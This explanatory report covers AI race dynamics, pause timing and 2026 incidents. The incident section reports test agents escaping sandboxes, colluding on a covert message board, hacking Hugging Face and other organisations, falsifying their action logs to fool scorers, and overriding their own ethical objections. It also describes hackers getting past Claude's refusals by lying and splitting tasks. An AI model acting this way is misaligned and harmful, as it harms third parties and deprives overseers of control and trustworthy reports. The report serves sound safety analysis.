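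Gan measures the pressure to hurry by asking how much safety a month of delay has to buy before a developer will accept it. The answer for three racing developers is 8.3% a month. In other words, if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50%, another month has to raise it to about 54%. The figure has three parts:

- Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, because money that comes a month later is worth slightly less.
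- The hazard externality, the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others, contributes 0.50. Each developer counts only a third of the harm it may cause, so it asks for three times as much safety in return for waiting.
- The contest for the prize contributes 7.5. A month's delay costs a developer about 2.5% of its expected payoff through worse odds, and counting only a third of the danger triples that too.

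If the developers chose one speed together, discounting would be their only remaining reason to hurry. No developer would lose ground to another, and together they would bear all the danger that their companies face. They would then accept a month's delay for a thirty-third of the safety gain they require when racing. Racing takes them through the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a chance of about 6% under a common rule.

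Developers go faster when they have more competitors. If the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers, the takeoff period lasts about 28 months with two developers and less than 15 with four. With each added rival, a developer has one more competitor to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the danger.

The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. If he removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If he removes the externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so neither order gives the true share. Gan reports both shares and their average, and repeats the calculation for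 a world in which racing carries a 25% risk.

| Chance of catastrophe when racing | Contest's share if removed first | Contest's share if removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the higher level of danger, the contest is on average the larger cause. At the lower level, the externality is.

Gan says these numbers are calibrated illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan also assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, then sets the strength of the contest at the level that would make them choose to do so. The 7.5 is therefore what remains after accounting for discounting and the externality. It would also include the effect of anything else that makes real companies hurry, such as national pride or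 a founder's wish to be first.

The calibration fails for some plausible inputs. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers would not choose the assumed speed, however strong the contest between them. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, but they do not assume a full-speed takeoff, and Gan reasonably expects the risk to be higher if there is one.

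The 69-month figure deserves even less weight than the 18-month one. To take that long, the developers would spend 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, which is close to stopping. They choose this because they lose little by waiting in the model, which discounts the future by only 3% a year and leaves out both the revenue they could earn from customers in the meantime and the benefits that better AI would bring to everyone else. The model's conclusion that developers who share a danger and compete for a prize will go faster than they would together choose is more believable than its estimate of how much faster.

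### An experiment with pairs of strangers

The models assume that players work out their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do in practice. They recruited participants online and paired them anonymously, with each playing a company in a technology race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and also paid more immediately. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

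A winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% maximum-risk groups, though Fernández Domingos and Han had expected more Safe play at 90%. People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played, though the researchers had expected it to. They had registered both predictions in advance.

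The rules may partly explain this. A single Unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who always played Safe. In a game that lasted the expected nine rounds, that move carried a risk of only 10% even in the 90% group, so a careful player could win almost as safely in one group as in the other.

The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, but this is weak evidence that lower risk encourages unsafe play. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the earlier results, and about 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics.

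The most interesting results come from unplanned analyses, in which people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. In the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). The finding is plausible, but another experiment should test it before anyone relies on it.

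Despite the paper's title, the evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker still. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the association was only just significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). In a simpler model, they were slightly less likely to switch. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these associations shows that one move caused the next, because every choice depends on the whole game so far.

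### From strangers to firms and states

The experiment tests only part of what the formal models describe. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so there was no hazard externality. People's incentives to play Unsafe came from the contest and the higher payments in each round. Real developers would also endanger others, which gives them less reason to be careful on their own and more reason to want a common rule.

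The players also saw each other's moves after every round. An AI company sees when a rival launches a product, but usually cannot see whether the rival skipped a test. If people do copy a rival's unsafe moves, companies may also copy moves they only suspect, and a false rumour could speed up a race as much as a real shortcut. This is speculation, since nobody in the experiment had to guess what a rival had done.

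Companies are in a different position from two strangers playing for £2, who cannot negotiate or build a reputation and will never meet again. Companies have staff who may resign, governments that may regulate them and many chances to respond to each other. Some of these differences could make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh note that when Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the capability frontier, several other heads of American AI companies soon voiced their support. But companies give up little by supporting the idea in public, and the models are about what they do once slowing down means giving up a lot.

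Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states differ more from the players than companies do. A company that loses a race loses money, while a government may fear losing its security or independence if its rival wins. Suppose that in the opening example each side counts disaster as an extra loss of 120, which is enough to make both careful. If each also counts the other's victory as a loss of 20, both again do better by rushing, even though they still take the danger seriously.

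## How danger builds up over time, and what delay buys

A developer that rushes takes some risk in every month that it uses and improves its systems, and that risk accumulates. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends on both how dangerous each month is and how long the dangerous period lasts. Going slower changes both, so it can lower or raise the total risk.

### From monthly hazard to total risk

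If the hazard (the rate at which catastrophe strikes) is 1% a month for a year, it adds up to 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe during the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. This is a little under 12% because each month's risk applies only if catastrophe hasn't already struck.

The gap between the total hazard and the probability of catastrophe widens as the hazard grows. A total hazard of 0.69 means a 50% chance of catastrophe, and 1.39 means 75%. A safeguard that halves each month's hazard cuts a total of 1.39 to 0.69, but it lowers the probability only from 75% to 50%.

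### State hazard and step hazard

Gan's model comparing racing developers with a common rule splits hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. It builds up month by month, because a system that might act against its developers has more chances to do so the longer it runs. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It builds up with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014).

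Gan's equation for the hazard λ at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (rate of change of F)] × e^(−S)

- F is capability, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month of a system with capability F.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Multiplying it by the rate at which capability is rising gives the step hazard per month.
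- S is the stock of safety knowledge. It starts at zero, and each addition of 0.69 halves both kinds of hazard.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 0.01, k is 0.2, and a developer raises capability by 0.1 a month. Without safety knowledge, the hazard is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.03 a month. Safety knowledge of 0.69 halves that to 0.015. If the developer now pauses, the step hazard disappears, but a hazard of 0.005 a month remains because the existing system is still running.

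### Why the last three months matter most

At full speed, Gan's takeoff period lasts 18 months. Capability takes about 15 months to reach the halfway point and only about three to cover the rest. Progress speeds up because computing power doubles every six months and because the final system, given the same computing power, makes research ten times as fast as the first system does.

Gan also assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale, and therefore in those last three months. The monthly hazard rises from less than 0.005 at the start to 1.2 at the end. A whole month at that final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe.

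Nobody has observed this pattern. Gan chose the three-quarters figure on the reasonable view that a more capable system is better able to escape control. Even if the danger were the same for every unit of capability, half of it would still fall in the last three months, because capability rises so fast then. But if systems are most dangerous when they first learn to deceive people, before anyone has practice at catching them, much more of the danger could come earlier.

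### A year's pause, worked through

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, capability stays constant and safety research continues with its usual 5% of computing power. Development then follows the same path it would have taken without the pause.

1. Without the pause, the total hazard is 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe.
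2. Safety research adds 0.086 to the stock of knowledge each month, or 1.03 in a year.
3. This multiplies every later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. The total falls to 0.49, which means a chance of about 39%.
4. The first system stays in use during the pause. It is fairly safe, with a state hazard of about 0.002 a month, so the year adds only 0.018. The total is 0.51, or a 40% chance.

A year's delay thus appears to cut the risk almost in half, but Gan chose the figure of 0.086 to make the answer 40%. A figure of about 0.037 would have made it 60%.

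The 75% and 40% figures both come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by the AI Futures Project. The post proposes that outside assessors estimate each company's risk and that the government cap it. To show how the cap might work, it describes hypothetical assessors who think a cap could cut the chance of irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The post gives these numbers "for the sake of example", and its authors say they are highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

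The 40% figure was for a system of continuing assessments, not a pause at the start. Gan says that treating it as a one-year pause was his own assumption. The match between his result and the AI Futures Project's figure is therefore not evidence for either.

### What the year is used for

The comparisons within the model are more useful than the 40% figure because they show how much the risk depends on how developers use the extra time. If they slow down steadily instead of pausing, so that the whole takeoff lasts 30 months, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 47%. The delay is again a year, but less of the safety knowledge is available before the early gains in capability, and developers spend longer using each dangerous system.

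A pause lowers the risk further, to 15%, if developers move their computing power from capability research to safety research. Safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 55%, but learning goes only about twice as fast, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the rest has diminishing returns. If developers instead use all their computing power to serve customers during the pause, learning runs at half its usual speed, and his formula gives a risk of 57%.

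To get the full benefit of a pause, developers also have to resume at the old pace. Computing power quadruples during a year's pause, so if they went back to spending half of it on capability research, they would finish the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18. The risk is 20% instead of 15% if the safety pause starts six weeks later and development is this fast afterward.

### When waiting does harm

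If nobody learns anything about safety, delay only lengthens the exposure to danger. In the invented example above, raising capability by 0.1 takes a month at full speed and adds 0.01 of state hazard and 0.02 of step hazard, or 0.03 in all. At half speed it takes two months. The step hazard is still 0.02, but the state hazard doubles, so the total is 0.04, a third more for the same progress.

Waiting another month is worthwhile when the knowledge gained, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, is greater than the hazard of keeping the current system in use for that month. At the start of Gan's takeoff period, the benefit of waiting is 0.086 × 1.39, or 0.12, while the added hazard is only 0.002. After month 15.9, a pause with the usual safety research does more harm than good, because the system in use is very dangerous by then and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. A year's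 pause just before the end of the period would make catastrophe about 99% likely, even if safety research continued.

The AI Futures Project gives nearly the opposite advice: slow down late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governing. Gan tests part of this argument. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period, and half of what researchers learn early is out of date by the end, the best time to begin a year's pause moves from the start to about month 9. Waiting until then lowers the risk only slightly, to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

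Much of the disagreement is about what happens to the dangerous system. Gan's pause leaves it in use, while the AI Futures Project wants a company that catches its system misbehaving to withdraw it and wait until there is a good remedy. Switching the system off removes its state hazard, which is the main drawback of a late pause, although the company loses the system's help with safety research. Gan's model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger continued, a late pause could prevent more harm. His result is therefore not a good reason for a company that has just built a dangerous system to press on to the next one.

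### The people who would die waiting

The only drawback of delay discussed so far is longer exposure to dangerous AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds that more people will die of other causes before AI can help them. About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) that did what people wanted might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to a risky operation for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette.

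His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average, and that they would live about another 1,400 if a safe superintelligence lowered everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, remaining life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

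Few people face that exact choice, because they could also launch later, when safety work has lowered the risk. In Bostrom's model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk of a launch is 30% and a year's safety work removes a tenth of it, or 3 percentage points. The 2.5% chance of dying matters only in the 70% of cases where the launch would have gone well, so waiting adds about 1.8 points of risk. That is less than the 3 points removed, so waiting is worth it. If the launch risk is 10%, a year's work removes 1 point and waiting adds more than 2, so launching now is better. Waiting is worth it when the launch risk is above about 19%.

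*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for different starting risks:

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

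Bostrom's decision-maker waits longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because useless work gives no reason to wait and very fast work needs only a short wait. Even after a long wait, the decision-maker still accepts considerable danger. Someone who starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year waits more than nine years, then launches with the chance still at 19%.

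Bostrom also considers people who value each future year 3% less than the one before. For them, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life are worth less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch at once. He argues that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the waits too, since the old, sick and poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait.

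Bostrom also considers that safety work may speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. In that case, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause before putting the system into general use, usually for a few months to a few years. This is closer to the AI Futures Project's advice than to Gan's. Bostrom counts no danger from the system during the pause because it is not yet in general use.

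### Growth against existential risk

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept for economic growth. In his model, which Bostrom summarises, AI speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year, and society chooses how long to run it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

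People who are already comfortable should risk much less for growth than a simple count of their extra income would suggest, as an invented example shows. Suppose a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points. If every doubling of income adds 1 point, a sixteenfold rise brings the year to 10 points, and it is worth taking up to a 40% chance of death to get it. Now suppose the first doubling adds 1 point and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain can then never exceed 2 points, so even unlimited wealth is not worth more than a 25% chance of death.

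Jones finds that people should tolerate much more danger from AI if it also lowers death rates. A person who values every year equally, for example, would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, even with no rise in income. The strongest case for accepting a high risk is therefore that AI could improve medicine. That case is weaker if narrower, less dangerous AI systems could provide better medicine. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough from such systems could justify a considerably longer wait.

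### Replies to the case against delay

The biggest omission is future generations. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive today and leaves the rest to later work. If the lives of future generations matter too, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the present population, while a few years' delay would do those generations very little harm. Bostrom notes that his earlier work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view, if they made extinction less likely.

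*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AGI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, such as nuclear war. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Suppose that each year those other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction and safety work again removes a tenth of the AI risk. Waiting is then worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1%, whereas the threshold in Bostrom's model is 19%. Binder was still surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept.

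Bostrom's model also exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and an equal chance of dying in each year, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate is less than 0.8% (170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people), because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. With the actual rate, and safety work removing a tenth of the risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to roughly 6%, instead of 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is then about a decade instead of eight months. The correction leaves his reasoning intact but makes the case for hurrying considerably weaker.

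People also care about more than life expectancy. They may want the world to outlast them, or want their children to be happy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic raised this point and predicted that people would quote the paper to argue for going faster, whatever its caveats. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint as the right one overall, but thought it worth examining as part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent. He is 58, older than most of the people who, by Bostrom's reckoning, could wait without losing too much.

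Bostrom's further argument, that a real pause might be much worse than an ideal one, does not depend on whose lives count. A pause could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work could move to secret programmes or less careful countries, or governments could build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause. Computing power could also build up, so that AI advanced suddenly as soon as the pause ended. These are good reasons to be careful about how to slow down, even if everyone agrees that a perfect pause would save lives.

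### What the answer depends on

Gan and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Gan's figure for safety research implies that it removes about 64% of the hazard each year. If that were right and the starting risk were 75%, the best delay under Bostrom's own formula would be between three and four years. Their conclusions differ mainly when safety research is slow.

Trying other values in Gan's formula shows how much the result depends on this. The table gives the chance of catastrophe with a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff period, for three levels of risk without the pause. The middle level matches the group Samotsvety's forecast of a 25% chance of misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and the lowest matches the most optimistic median from the surveys of AI researchers. Both may be too low for a full-speed takeoff.

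| Safety knowledge gained each month | 75% without the pause | 25% without the pause | 5% without the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 5.1% |
| Half of Gan's figure | 57% | 16% | 3.1% |
| Gan's figure | 40% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Twice Gan's figure | 17% | 4% | 0.7% |

Delay can be worthwhile even when the starting risk is low. Suppose the risk is 5%, only people alive today count, and AI would have saved all 62 million people who die during a one-year pause. The pause would still save more lives on average than it lost if safety research were about a fifth as productive as Gan assumes. If safety research achieved nothing, the pause would lose those 62 million lives and make catastrophe slightly more likely.

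Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth because, as Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Researchers can count the faults they find and fix, but they do not know how many dangerous ones remain.

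## AI agents that acted outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in revealed some of the faults OpenAI had missed. Other developers then checked their own tests and found similar incidents.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend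 to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale to the public.

The problems began two months earlier, when agents in training could not get a file they needed and left notes asking other agents for it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The notes grew into a message board on an internal service that supplied the agents with software. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both problems around that time.

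On 26 June agents took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided they did not need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders then discovered the takeover, rebuilt the service, and let the tests resume on 7 July. The response leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

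Agents were back on the internet on 8 July and soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data, along with passwords and keys to other systems. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used someone's account at another service. By 19 July agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

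Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, partly with the help of AI, and cut off the agents on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm led OpenAI to investigate the intrusion into its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials. That was on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents reach the internet. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

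### What outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to spend six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had started used the message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that the group could learn from the result.

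Hugging Face at first believed that the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR concluded instead that they broke in mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce a correct answer to any task without doing the work, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answers, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents also practised falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

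Much of this persistence came from impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Training had also taught the agents to look for ways around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent meant to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one training run went on.

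Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One stopped because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes to act. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". But METR found that more than 90% of the agents already established on the board when the attack began soon joined in.

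The investigation had weaknesses. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the company cut nothing important to its conclusions without a note in the text. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had joined the attack, to search and summarise them. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. METR's account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than the break-in itself, which is well established because Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from its own records.

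### Break-ins during other tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. The models' task was to find a secret hidden in a fictional target's network. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had left them with access.

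| Model | Runs | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then went further into a security company's network | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
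| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found them on 24 July, notified the organisations three days later and told the public on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs where it had deliberately allowed access to the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took some of these actions. The rate, about 8% of runs, is not comparable with Anthropic's figure because an unsanctioned action may be much less serious than a break-in. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios.

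### Faulty tests and missed alarms

OpenAI gave its models tests that included tasks that may have had no solution, and Anthropic's tests had an internet connection that was not supposed to exist. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access but had not forbidden them to use it, so when the statement turned out to be false, the models had no clear instruction about where to stop. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to state limits as orders.

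OpenAI's alarms worked in June and early July, but the people who responded did not understand what they had found. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats this failure as central to the case. Anthropic, by contrast, watched some dangerous tests live but usually checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards, so nothing alerted it to the three break-ins. More monitoring would probably have caught them sooner, but it would also have given staff more alarms to judge. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms.

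Both companies disclosed their break-ins within a week of discovering them, so most of the delay came from slow detection. OpenAI could still have said more, and earlier. Its staff knew in May that agents were escaping to the internet, and a warning then might have made other companies more watchful. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that even OpenAI's full account in August left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. METR partly filled this gap by confirming that the instructions allowed agents to use only one specified weakness for each task.

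### Whether competition was to blame

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides the best evidence that haste contributed. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (the tasks a model practises on, with their tools and scoring) faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating.

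To see what such faults might do, Anthropic then trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. Hurried training could therefore plausibly lead to break-ins, although this was an extreme case because Anthropic had picked the faulty environments on purpose. The company suspects that flaws it had failed to remove contributed to its own three incidents, but has not shown that they did.

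OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July also looks hasty, since it had found a serious takeover only two days earlier. It already had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors after learning what to look for.

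But even a developer without rivals would have good reason to run these tests. They are meant to show what a model can do before its release, and testers switch off safeguards that would hide this. The UK institute doesn't sell AI products or compete with developers, but models went beyond their limits in its tests too. Anthropic had also been willing to slow down before any of these break-ins came to light. In February it threw away three days of training after noticing signs of cheating, and in the spring it moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

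Competition probably made the failures more likely by speeding up training and leaving less time to secure the tests. But OpenAI's account does not link the July restart to a rival or a launch date, and METR did not investigate how the company had responded to the warnings. Showing that competition caused the restart would take staff testimony or internal schedules. Whatever the reason for the tests, they still amounted to unsafe deployment, because the developers were running models that could break out of, or accidentally leave, the environments meant to contain them.

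### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Many reports called OpenAI's agents "rogue", which suggests that they had turned against their makers. Willison prefers to call the attack accidental. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic at first described its own incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

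There is a good case for treating these incidents as engineering failures. People set impossible tasks, left a connection open and misjudged alarms, and blaming a rogue machine makes it easier to overlook those mistakes. Ordinary engineering can also reduce the danger. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold.

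A faulty sandbox explains how the agents got out, but not why agents that recognised the attack as wrong went ahead with it. People who worry about misalignment have attacks like this in mind, and such attacks don't require an AI system to hate its makers or long for freedom. A month later, Anthropic added two alignment problems to the operational ones it had identified: its models had explained away signs that their targets were real, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task.

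Calling the agents "rogue" is still misleading if it implies a settled plan against humanity. They were trying to pass a test, and METR found that when they discussed falsifying records, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. This fits Barak's idea of bounded misalignment. But agents running on two different models, with different tasks, adopted one another's goals within hours of finding a way to talk, which is less encouraging for his hope that one AI can safely monitor another.

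### What the damage was, and what it can tell us

The known harm was modest, far below intermediate harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives no figure for the cost but says the company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI shut down the research model and delayed other work, at what it calls "significant cost". The reported harm to the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked was mainly stolen credentials and exposed data.

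The limited damage offers little reassurance, partly because it reflected the agents' limited goal of passing the test. They had administrator access to systems at two companies and could probably have destroyed a great deal if that had helped them pass. The Decoder reports that METR believes investigations should examine whether agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, but METR's own agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. The agents' behavior was also easy to understand afterwards because they had written down their plans. A more capable system that did not reveal its plans could do more damage before anyone noticed.

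The incidents are also a poor basis for predicting disaster. In OpenAI's case, an unusually persistent model faced impossible tasks without the usual safeguards, often with a far larger reasoning budget than customers can buy. More capable models may also be better at identifying when to stop. Of the three Anthropic models, only the newest stopped after identifying its target as real, though Anthropic rightly warns against seeing a trend in three isolated cases. A better guide would be to give successive models the same tests under the same safeguards and record how often and how far each one exceeds its limits.

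## Cyberattacks, pathogens and military escalation

The agents that broke into Hugging Face went beyond what their developer had asked for. AI can also do serious harm by doing what its users want, if those users are spies, terrorists or hostile governments. A rushed release makes this more likely, because the developer may start selling a new capability before it can detect misuse and before likely victims have had time to prepare.

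### Spies with AI help

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its AI coding tool, to break into organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

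People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, but Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude's mistakes held the hackers back. It exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as saying it had working passwords when it did not, so they had to check its results.

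Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The hackers got around the training by lying about who they were and splitting the attack into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity, and banned their accounts over the next ten days as it worked out how far the campaign had spread.

The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company does not compare the campaign with what the same hackers could have done without AI. The case shows that AI can do most of the work in a hacking campaign for a skilled and well-funded group. It is weaker evidence about amateurs, but Anthropic expects less experienced groups to follow since the hackers relied mostly on freely available tools. Attackers also used AI to help break into Mexican government agencies.

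Anthropic's account gives no evidence that it rushed the release of Claude Code. But Anthropic also reported that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks had been doubling every six months in its tests. At that rate, a safeguard that takes a year to build will have to work on systems four times as capable of cyberattacks as the one it was designed for.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

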